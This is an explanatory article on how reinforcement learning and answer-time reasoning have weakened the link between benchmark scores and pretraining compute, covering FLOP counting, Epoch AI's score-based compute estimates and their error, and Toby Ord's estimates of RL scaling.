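# Reinforcement learning, test-time reasoning and the link between benchmark scores and pretraining compute

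## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning at answer time

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its parameters, the billions of numerical weights that training adjusts. A model's training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train it. Until 2024, models with more training compute tended to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The relation was loose, but regular enough that an outsider could estimate a model's training compute from its scores and compare the estimate with the developer's claim.

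Two techniques have weakened the link between benchmark scores and pretraining compute. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model generates many attempts at a problem and training favours the attempts that succeed. In test-time reasoning, the trained model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Both can raise scores a great deal without any increase in pretraining compute.

### From raw text to a finished model

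Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The developer runs a huge corpus through the network, which predicts each token from the ones before it. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to mark the predictions. The result is a base model, which continues a passage fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

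Most developers describe this process only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, gives an unusually complete account because it publishes the data, code and intermediate versions for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then a short extension that teaches the model to handle long documents. The midtraining mix includes instructions and worked reasoning, so this stage partly overlaps with post-training.

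Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good responses from curated prompt-response pairs. The Olmo team followed this with preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scorer may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or a rule that compares the final answer with the known correct answer.

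On a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation. About 47 of those days went to pretraining in the broad sense and nine to post-training. The final post-training run needed less than nine days, because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. The team later extended the RL stage for Olmo 3.1 Think, and companies with larger budgets may divide training time quite differently.

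After release, the model's parameters stay fixed. Generating each token for a user still takes computation, but developers count this as inference, not training compute.

### Counting the arithmetic of pretraining

The usual rule for pretraining compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters means a second pass through the network in reverse, at roughly twice the cost of the first. Two plus four is six, so

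FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A hypothetical model has 10 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and is trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. Its pretraining compute is 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling either the parameters or the text doubles the total. The rule leaves out a term that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues judged that term small as long as the network's internal width exceeds about a twelfth of the passage length in tokens, so the estimate needs a correction for very long training passages.

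The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which split parts of each layer into many parallel blocks called experts. A small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging models of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion active parameters for each token. In a dense model, the two numbers are equal. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the model with Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters in total but uses eleven times as many per token. Using the total in the formula would overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute by a factor of 18. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a database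 of AI models, therefore counts only the active experts, as its *Estimation* explains.

The hardware gives a second estimate of training compute, chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation, where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a real run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. Olmo 3's published details are enough to try both methods. Six times 32 billion parameters times the 5.5 trillion tokens of its first pretraining phase comes to about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That phase took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 on 1,024, and at the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second those chips could have performed 3.5 × 10²⁴. The two figures agree if utilisation was about 30%, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range, but the Olmo durations include crashes and restarts, which lower measured utilisation. When a developer discloses token counts and chip-hours,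 an outsider can check the compute figure for consistency without using benchmark scores, though the developer could falsify both disclosures together.

Definitions of training compute start to diverge at post-training. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from the main training figure. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, asks for a cumulative figure for all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes failed experiments and the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A small model that gains much of its ability this way can have a correctly reported compute figure far below what its scores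 would suggest.

### What changed with reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which Epoch AI has called the first reasoning model. Earlier models could write out intermediate steps when asked. OpenAI applied large-scale reinforcement learning to these steps, known as the chain of thought, and let the model produce many of them before answering. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that performance improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer.

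OpenAI kept the training method to itself. DeepSeek published one in January 2025 with its model R1, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set it out in enough detail to follow. They started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. For each problem the model generated 16 attempts. A rule gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the required format. The algorithm then compared every reward r with those of the other attempts in its group:

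advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, ignoring format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the text in the right attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones, with a limit on the size of each update. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt's reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

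So the method needs a base model that already gets hard problems right some of the time. Guo and colleagues credit the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text with enabling the model to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can select. Pretraining still matters for the final score, but reinforcement learning now amplifies its contribution.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, with reinforcement learning alone, over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length, because longer reasoning led to correct answers more often and training reinforced whatever led to correct answers. At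 about step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The released R1 went through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

The second part of the change happens when the model answers. On AIME 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when it ranked 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function and kept the best. All three o1 results come from the same trained model and differ in how much computation OpenAI used per question. In an essay on the value of reasoning training, Epoch AI judged that early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute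 than the models they were built from. This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not published the number.

Reasoning tokens make up the text that a model generates before its final answer. OpenAI charges for them as output and reports how many there were, but hides the tokens themselves. In 2024 it gave its reasons as user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the raw chain of thought. The sample usage record in OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens, so the customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only 162. Harder problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

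By 2026, reasoning at answer time had become the ordinary way to run a strong model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reasons at a "medium" setting by default, and the settings across OpenAI's models run from "none" to "xhigh". OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, offers a common set of effort levels and token budgets for them. Developers also sell or release reasoning and non-reasoning versions side by side. For example, the Olmo team made Olmo 3 Think and the terser Olmo 3 Instruct from the same base. A benchmark score is now incomplete without its effort setting, because the same parameters can give different scores at different settings.

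### Compute claims and the reasons to check them

Few developers now publish the training compute figures that a check needs. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on disclosure and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, with training compute among the most opaque topics. The questions and the list of companies had changed, so the two averages are not fully comparable, but some disclosure did decline. AI21 Labs, for example, gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025. Companies that release their model weights can also disclose little about them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Companies that do publish a figure may have reasons to distort it. European Union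 law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and the provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The notice includes the provider's own compute estimate, as another law firm, Freshfields, points out, and the Commission accepts any method that the provider believes accurate to within 30%. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with enforcement powers starting on 2 August 2026. A company slightly over the threshold would therefore avoid trouble by reporting a figure slightly under it. A low figure also suggests clever engineering, which is partly why DeepSeek's cost claims drew so much attention. A company seeking investors or customers, however, may want to look as though it trains at the largest scale. Epoch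 AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute spending at the three companies it examined, so even an accurate figure for the last run reveals little about what the model cost to develop. Regulators therefore have an interest in an independent check, as would governments that agreed to limit AI development. Inspecting the chips is not an easy substitute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that large training runs and other AI work look alike at the level of the chip, because both are basic arithmetic. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers a developer who wants to prove that it never trained a model above some threshold, which involves accounting for everything else its data centres did.

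Benchmark scores are easier to obtain, because anyone with access to a model can measure them without the developer's cooperation, but it is unclear whether they still indicate pretraining compute. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B have about the same number of parameters, and the Olmo team estimates that it used roughly a sixth as many training tokens as Qwen. By the counting rule, their pretraining compute differs by about the same factor. Yet the two models score 80.6% and 80.8% on AIME 2024, and Olmo leads by 78.1% to 70.9% on AIME 2025. Someone who saw only those scores would guess that the models used similar compute, or that Olmo used more. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen leads by 67.3% to 57.5%, as expected from the compute. This is a single pair of models with different training data and post-training, so it can't show how much of the mismatch comes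 from reinforcement learning.

A high benchmark score from a model with modest declared pretraining compute used to be a reason to doubt the developer's claim. Now it may only mean that the developer did its reinforcement learning well and let the model write 20,000 tokens before answering. How much doubt is still warranted depends on how many points those two techniques can add to a given base model, and on whether there are benchmarks where they add almost none.

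## Estimating training compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes nothing about how it trained a model, outsiders can still test the model and estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI has done this for many models in its database and documents the method in detail. The estimate serves as a capability check when compared with a developer's claim.

The curves behind the method come from forecasting. David Owen first worked in the opposite direction, from compute to scores, in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He gathered 36 models from 11 architectures, spanning a 100,000-fold range of compute. For each model, he used scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs, to estimate its error at predicting text, given its size and amount of training data. He converted that error into "scaled compute", the compute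 needed to reach it with the best possible balance between parameters and data. Then he fitted a curve to predict benchmark scores from scaled compute.

To test the curves, Owen hid the models with the most compute, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden scores. For models with ten times more compute than those he fitted, his predictions of overall scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench (a large collection of varied tasks) were off by 6 percentage points on average. Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. More than half of these predictions came within 10% error, but a minority were far off, and curves fitted only to weak models could not predict a steep rise.

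### From a score to a compute figure

Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores by reading the compute-to-score curves in reverse. It describes the procedure in its documentation and gives the working details in a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

1. Collect models with known training compute, along with their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores as a function of training compute.
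3. Take a model whose compute is unknown, find its score on each curve and read off the matching compute.
4. Take the median of these readings across all the benchmarks.
5. Leave out some of the known models, repeat the fit without them and see how close the estimates come to their true compute.

Where there is other evidence, such as the number of chips a developer owns, Epoch AI combines it with the result.

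The algebra of step 3 is short. In the simplest version of a sigmoid, s is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets the steepness:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))).

Solving for x gives the compute:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s)).

The effect of a small score error on the compute estimate depends on the score. If k is 0.48, the curve climbs about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at its middle. Near a score of 50%, a 3-point error changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.8. Near 95%, the same error changes it by a factor of eleven or more, because the curve is almost flat there. Epoch AI describes the same limit in its newer index of model capabilities. When a model's capability far exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, its score is close to 100% and the benchmark can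 no longer measure that capability.

A curve fitted to old models would overestimate the compute of a new one, because developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore fitted a curve to Meta's Llama 3 family alone and kept only the reference models that scored at least as high as that curve predicts for their compute.

That filter makes sense for estimating compute but is less suited to catching false claims. The "known" compute of a reference model usually rests on what its developer disclosed, often parameter and token counts. If a developer understated those, its model would look unusually efficient, pass the filter, and pull the curve towards lower compute for every model estimated afterwards. A model whose developer overstated its compute would be more likely to be dropped. Epoch AI also warns against using the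 score-based estimates to study how scores relate to compute, since the estimates already assume that relation.

### Twelve points per tenfold

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, measured how steeply scores rise with training compute on two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a carefully checked subset of GPQA's graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rise by about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond for every tenfold increase in compute, and by about 17 points on MATH Level 5, with much more noise. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models barely beat guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some do worse because they misunderstand the question format. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, scored 6% on questions with four options, so its score is no use for estimating its compute.

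The data that Epoch AI published with these slopes give a sense of the scatter:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10²³ | 32% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 30% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 29% | 19% |
| Qwen2 72B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 39% |
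| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 45% |

With the slopes, anyone can do a rough inversion by hand. In place of a fitted curve, take a straight line through one reference model:

log₁₀(compute) = log₁₀(reference compute) + (score − reference score) / slope.

Alibaba's Qwen2 72B can be used to test the method, with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference. Epoch AI estimates Qwen2's training compute at 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the number of parameters and training tokens. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen2 scores 13 points lower than Llama. At 12 points per order of magnitude of compute, that implies 1.08 orders of magnitude less compute, or 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is very close to Epoch AI's figure. On MATH Level 5, however, Qwen2 scores only 2 points lower. At 17 points per order of magnitude, that implies 0.12 orders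 of magnitude less compute, or 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly ten times Epoch AI's figure.

The good result on GPQA Diamond is also partly luck. With Llama 3 70B as the reference, the two models have the same score, so the estimate is 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI avoids depending on one reference or one benchmark by fitting a curve through many models and taking the median over many benchmarks.

Anthropic has not published the training compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Llama 3.1 405B as the reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GPQA Diamond score of 56% implies about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its MATH Level 5 score of 46% implies 4.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's full procedure gives 3.6 × 10²⁵. The only outside check is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost "a few $10M's" to train.

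In the table, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, released three months apart, have the same training compute, which Epoch AI lists as 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The later model scores 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17 points higher on MATH Level 5. By Denain's slope, a 17-point gain corresponds to a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI ran the two models through different hosting services and with different sampling settings, which may account for part of the gap. DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B both score 42% on GPQA Diamond, although Nemotron used 18 times as much compute.

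Denain notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older ones with the same compute, and attributes this to algorithmic progress. Much of R1's lead comes from reinforcement learning. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Generating that text took about a quarter of Phi-4's pretraining compute budget, according to an essay that Epoch AI published with policy writers at Google DeepMind. So some of what Denain calls algorithmic progress is not an improvement in pretraining.

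### The size of the error

Epoch AI measured the error of its full procedure by leaving out models with known compute, one or several at a time, and estimating them from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen2 was very close, at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true 3.0 × 10²⁴. The worst was for DeepSeek-V2, at 4.6 × 10²⁴ against 1.0 × 10²⁴. Using the procedure to check DeepSeek's claim in mid-2024 would have suggested that the company had hidden almost four-fifths of its compute. The procedure overestimated DeepSeek-V2 because the model was efficient, not because it had the kind of reasoning training used in later models.

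Differences in how testers run a benchmark add to the error. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that the evaluation settings differed, but it could not identify the cause because developers often don't publish their prompts. At a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 10-point gap changes the compute estimate by a factor of nearly seven. An outsider who mixes developers' own scores with independent ones could therefore mistake a difference in prompts for a false claim.

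Epoch AI assigns every entry in its database one of three confidence levels, however it made the estimate. According to its *Changelog*, it has defined these levels as 90% confidence intervals since June 2024.

- "Confident" means within a factor of 3. An entry qualifies if the developer reported the figure directly, or if the estimate needs no guesswork. Guessing the chips' utilisation is acceptable here, because typical values vary so little.
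- "Likely" means within a factor of 10. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical language model trained for one week on a single chip. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, and those details could change the compute by a factor of four.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31, or about one and a half orders of magnitude. These estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for details that nobody reported. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example, because its estimate depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

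The confidence level applies to the least certain of compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a model with a well-supported compute figure can still have a low level. The score-based method has an error range of up to a factor of 5, which is too wide for "Confident" but within "Likely". This error range holds only for the kind of model that Epoch AI tested the method on.

Errors of this size matter most near a legal threshold. An estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP that is uncertain by a factor of 3 covers a range from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵, so it is too imprecise to show whether the model falls under the European Union's rules on systemic risk. Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. To find candidates, it looked for models whose benchmark scores matched those of the weakest of three models it placed above 10²⁵ FLOP: the original GPT-4,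 Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. A rough method is good enough for finding candidates, since a wrong one only leads to some extra research.

### Understated and overstated compute

A score higher than other models reach with the claimed compute suggests that the developer understated the figure, and a lower score suggests that the developer overstated it.

Both inferences assume that scores rise mainly because of pretraining compute. That was reasonable when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, since pretraining then made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind essay. The essay also describes other ways to raise scores that have since become more important, including reasoning training, distillation from larger models, and tools such as web search. Developers can use any of these to raise a score while adding little to the compute figure they declare.

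Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then raises its GPQA Diamond score by 12 points through reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The model now scores like an ordinary one pretrained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer truthfully declares 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a check based on the score will wrongly suggest that the developer hid nine-tenths of its compute. If the developer falsely declares 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the declaration will pass the check.

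The second error is harder to correct because nobody has a reason to ask for token counts and chip records when an exaggerated claim fits the scores. A developer who is falsely suspected can produce those records, which may settle the matter.

A model can also score below the line without its developer having overstated its compute. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, and a straight line from Llama 3.1 405B puts its compute at about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's hardware-based estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is 17 times higher. If OpenAI had published that figure, the check would have made it look greatly exaggerated, when the gap arose because GPT-4 was more than a year older than Llama 3.1 and less efficient. The reference models therefore need to be about the same age as the model being tested, which gets harder as fewer developers disclose enough for their models to serve as references.

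### Models released since 2025

Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, for which it can greatly overestimate training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, scored 81% on MATH Level 5, 36 points above Llama 3.1 405B. The straight-line inversion gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for that score, but Epoch AI thinks o1-mini probably used less than 10²⁵, so the estimate is some 500 times too high. On GPQA Diamond, where o1-mini scored 61%, the inversion gives 2.6 × 10²⁶, still at least 26 times too high. A straight line is crude this far above the reference models, but no plausible curve would remove errors of that size. Researchers can instead use the calculation to express the effect of reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to raise the score as much.

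Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from around the middle of 2025, gives no compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI included them because they probably build on base models that were already that large, and because their developers had enough chips. It also declined to use scores for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model was newer than the ones it had estimated from scores, so algorithmic progress would have made its compute look larger than it was. The latest model whose figure seems to be based on scores is GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 without reasoning training, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

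Later in 2025, benchmark scores no longer reliably showed even which of two models had used more training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. This conclusion is based on Epoch AI's own estimates, since OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

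For newer models, Epoch AI relies on other evidence. It estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute from Anthropic's comments about cost, and Grok-3's from xAI's hardware and training time. For Grok 4, a reasoning model, Epoch AI used the number of chip-hours to estimate the cost of the run in two ways. One used chip rental rates, and the other used depreciation on purchased chips plus electricity. Both came to about $490 million. This approach works only if the developer or the press reveals something about the hardware.

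The documentation still describes the score-based method, and the changelog, whose last entry is from July 2025, mentions no change to it. Epoch AI's newer *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale without assuming any relation between training compute and performance. Epoch AI has also begun to estimate how much compute whole companies use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These totals can put an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used for one model, but they do not show how much it actually used.

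## Compute accounting: why one score no longer identifies one compute figure

Reading compute off a benchmark curve works when pretraining compute is the main difference between two models of the same age. Since o1, three other quantities can each move a score by tens of points, so the calculation needs four inputs:

- P, the FLOP spent on pretraining
- R, the FLOP spent on reinforcement learning
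- T, the FLOP spent on one answer, which for a given model grows with the number of tokens it writes
- A, algorithmic efficiency, a multiplier for how far better data, network designs and training methods stretch each FLOP

A score is a function of all four, s = f(P, R, T, A). One measured score gives one equation, and infinitely many combinations of P, R, T and A satisfy it.

The steady gain in points per tenfold increase in compute also appears at answer time. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derived it from a model in which reasoning is a random search through a network of learned skills. A rough version of f is therefore a sum of logarithms:

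s = s₀ + p·log₁₀(A × P) + r·log₁₀R + t·log₁₀T.

Here s₀ is a constant for the benchmark, and p, r and t are the points gained from a tenfold increase in pretraining, RL and answer-time compute. Solving for pretraining compute gives

log₁₀P = (s − s₀ − r·log₁₀R − t·log₁₀T) / p − log₁₀A.

Any error about R, T or A affects the estimate of P, and an error about A carries over in full. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, so being wrong by one year about how advanced a model's algorithms are shifts the estimate of P by a factor of 2 to 6.

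Two invented models illustrate how the same score can come from very different amounts of training compute. For the AIME mathematics competition, take p = 45, r = 15 and t = 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, rounded values that follow from Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). Model X uses 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 10²² for RL and 4 × 10¹⁴ for each answer, which is about 2,000 tokens from a network with 100 billion active parameters. Model Y uses only 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, but 10²³ for RL and 4 × 10¹⁵ for each answer. Y loses 45 points relative to X because it has less pretraining, but gains 15 from RL and 30 from longer answers. If X scores 60%, so does Y, although X used about nine times as much training compute in total.

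The tester controls one of the four quantities, the compute used per answer. Limiting Y to X's budget of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer would lower its score to 30%. With X as the reference, that score gives an estimate of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Y's pretraining compute, which is still 2.2 times too high because Y's extra RL counts as pretraining.

Epoch AI estimated in its essay on GPT-5 that reasoning techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of ten, but warned that the figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. In its example, a developer who spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older kinds of post-training gets the same performance as one who spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new techniques.

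The sum of logarithms is too simple because it treats the four quantities as independent. RL teaches a model to make use of long answers, so t is small in a base model and much larger after RL. RL also does little to improve a weak base model. In experiments on a small model (20 million parameters), *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

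### Ord's estimates from OpenAI's charts

Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, worked from two charts that OpenAI published side by side when it announced o1. One plots AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other plots it against answer-time compute, both with compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI first published the charts without numbers on the compute axes. A later version has relative values, which confirm that each compute axis spans a factor of about 100.

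In Ord's reading, using 100 times more compute per answer raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Using 100 times more compute for RL training raises it from about 33% to 66%, or about 16 points per tenfold increase. Because each tenfold increase in RL compute adds roughly half as much accuracy, going from 20% to 80% through RL takes about 10,000 times more RL compute.

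Ord then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. In a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as training compute grows by four orders of magnitude. OpenAI's comparison of the finished models is consistent with this pattern. o3 had ten times as much RL compute as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, so a tenfold increase in RL compute had about the same effect as a threefold increase in answer length. The answer-time slope also appears in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

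To include pretraining in the comparison, Ord used older estimates, one of them from experiments with board games, that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more compute at answer time. By his RL rate, the same gain would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Three tenfold increases in answer-time compute add 30 points each, so two tenfold increases in pretraining compute add 90 points, which gives p = 45. Ord calls the conversion an educated guess, and this is the least well supported of his three slopes because none of OpenAI's charts provides evidence for it.

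### How much weight the charts can bear

The figure of 10,000 is approximate. A straight line through 33% and 66% implies that moving from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times more RL compute. An S-curve through the same two points, which flattens towards 0% and 100%, implies about 11,000 times more. The same two methods give about 7,400 and 4,500 for the o3 chart. The estimates therefore agree to within a factor of two or three for OpenAI's early reasoning models on AIME. Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any other benchmark, and other leading companies keep such curves confidential.

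OpenAI's presenters did not say whether the horizontal axis of the o3 chart shows RL compute or all training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it almost certainly shows RL compute. The earliest point on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's final compute and already scores about 25% on AIME, which a model with so little total training could hardly do. If the axis showed all training compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 from partly pretrained models.

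Neither training chart gives the answer length at each stage, which is a harder problem. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer answers as its RL went on. If o1 did too, the RL chart combines the effect of R with some of the effect of T, and RL at a fixed answer length raises scores less than Ord's slope suggests.

GPT-5 matches o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, with about a third of the tokens. Ord notes that this would fit a further tenfold rise in RL compute, but he has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't test the rule.

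Epoch AI responded to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that, for tasks a model can solve at all, more compute at answer time often raises scores more efficiently than more RL. It thinks the returns to answer-time compute may be better than Ord says, because he mostly leaves out methods such as generating many answers and picking the best. But it doubts the 10,000 figure, since the charts have few points and outsiders can't see the details that scaling trends depend on.

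The compute needed for a given score also depends on the RL method. Epoch AI cites a laboratory comparison in which a newer method gained more than twice as many points per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the gain per tenfold increase would halve the number of such increases needed, so the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, the same as for answer-time compute. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the result may not hold at their scale. Still, OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the total cost, and Epoch AI expects that developers have since improved it a good deal, mostly through better and more varied training tasks. xAI claims a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of its training for Grok 4. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a sixfold gain in RL efficiency would be worth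 about 12 points on AIME with no extra compute.

Ord also gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns from RL in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 bits late in training. In RL with pass-or-fail marking, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives at most one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token, or some 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, and that learning whether a solution worked may be more useful than learning the exact wording of a forum comment.

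A constant penalty can't explain a shallower slope, though, because on a logarithmic scale it only shifts the whole RL curve sideways. The penalty has to grow during training, as it would if answers got longer. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of the steps. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more steps, and if accuracy grows with the logarithm of the steps, the slope halves. That would account for part of Ord's gap between RL and pretraining. It also suggests that a developer who kept answers short during RL would get a steeper slope.

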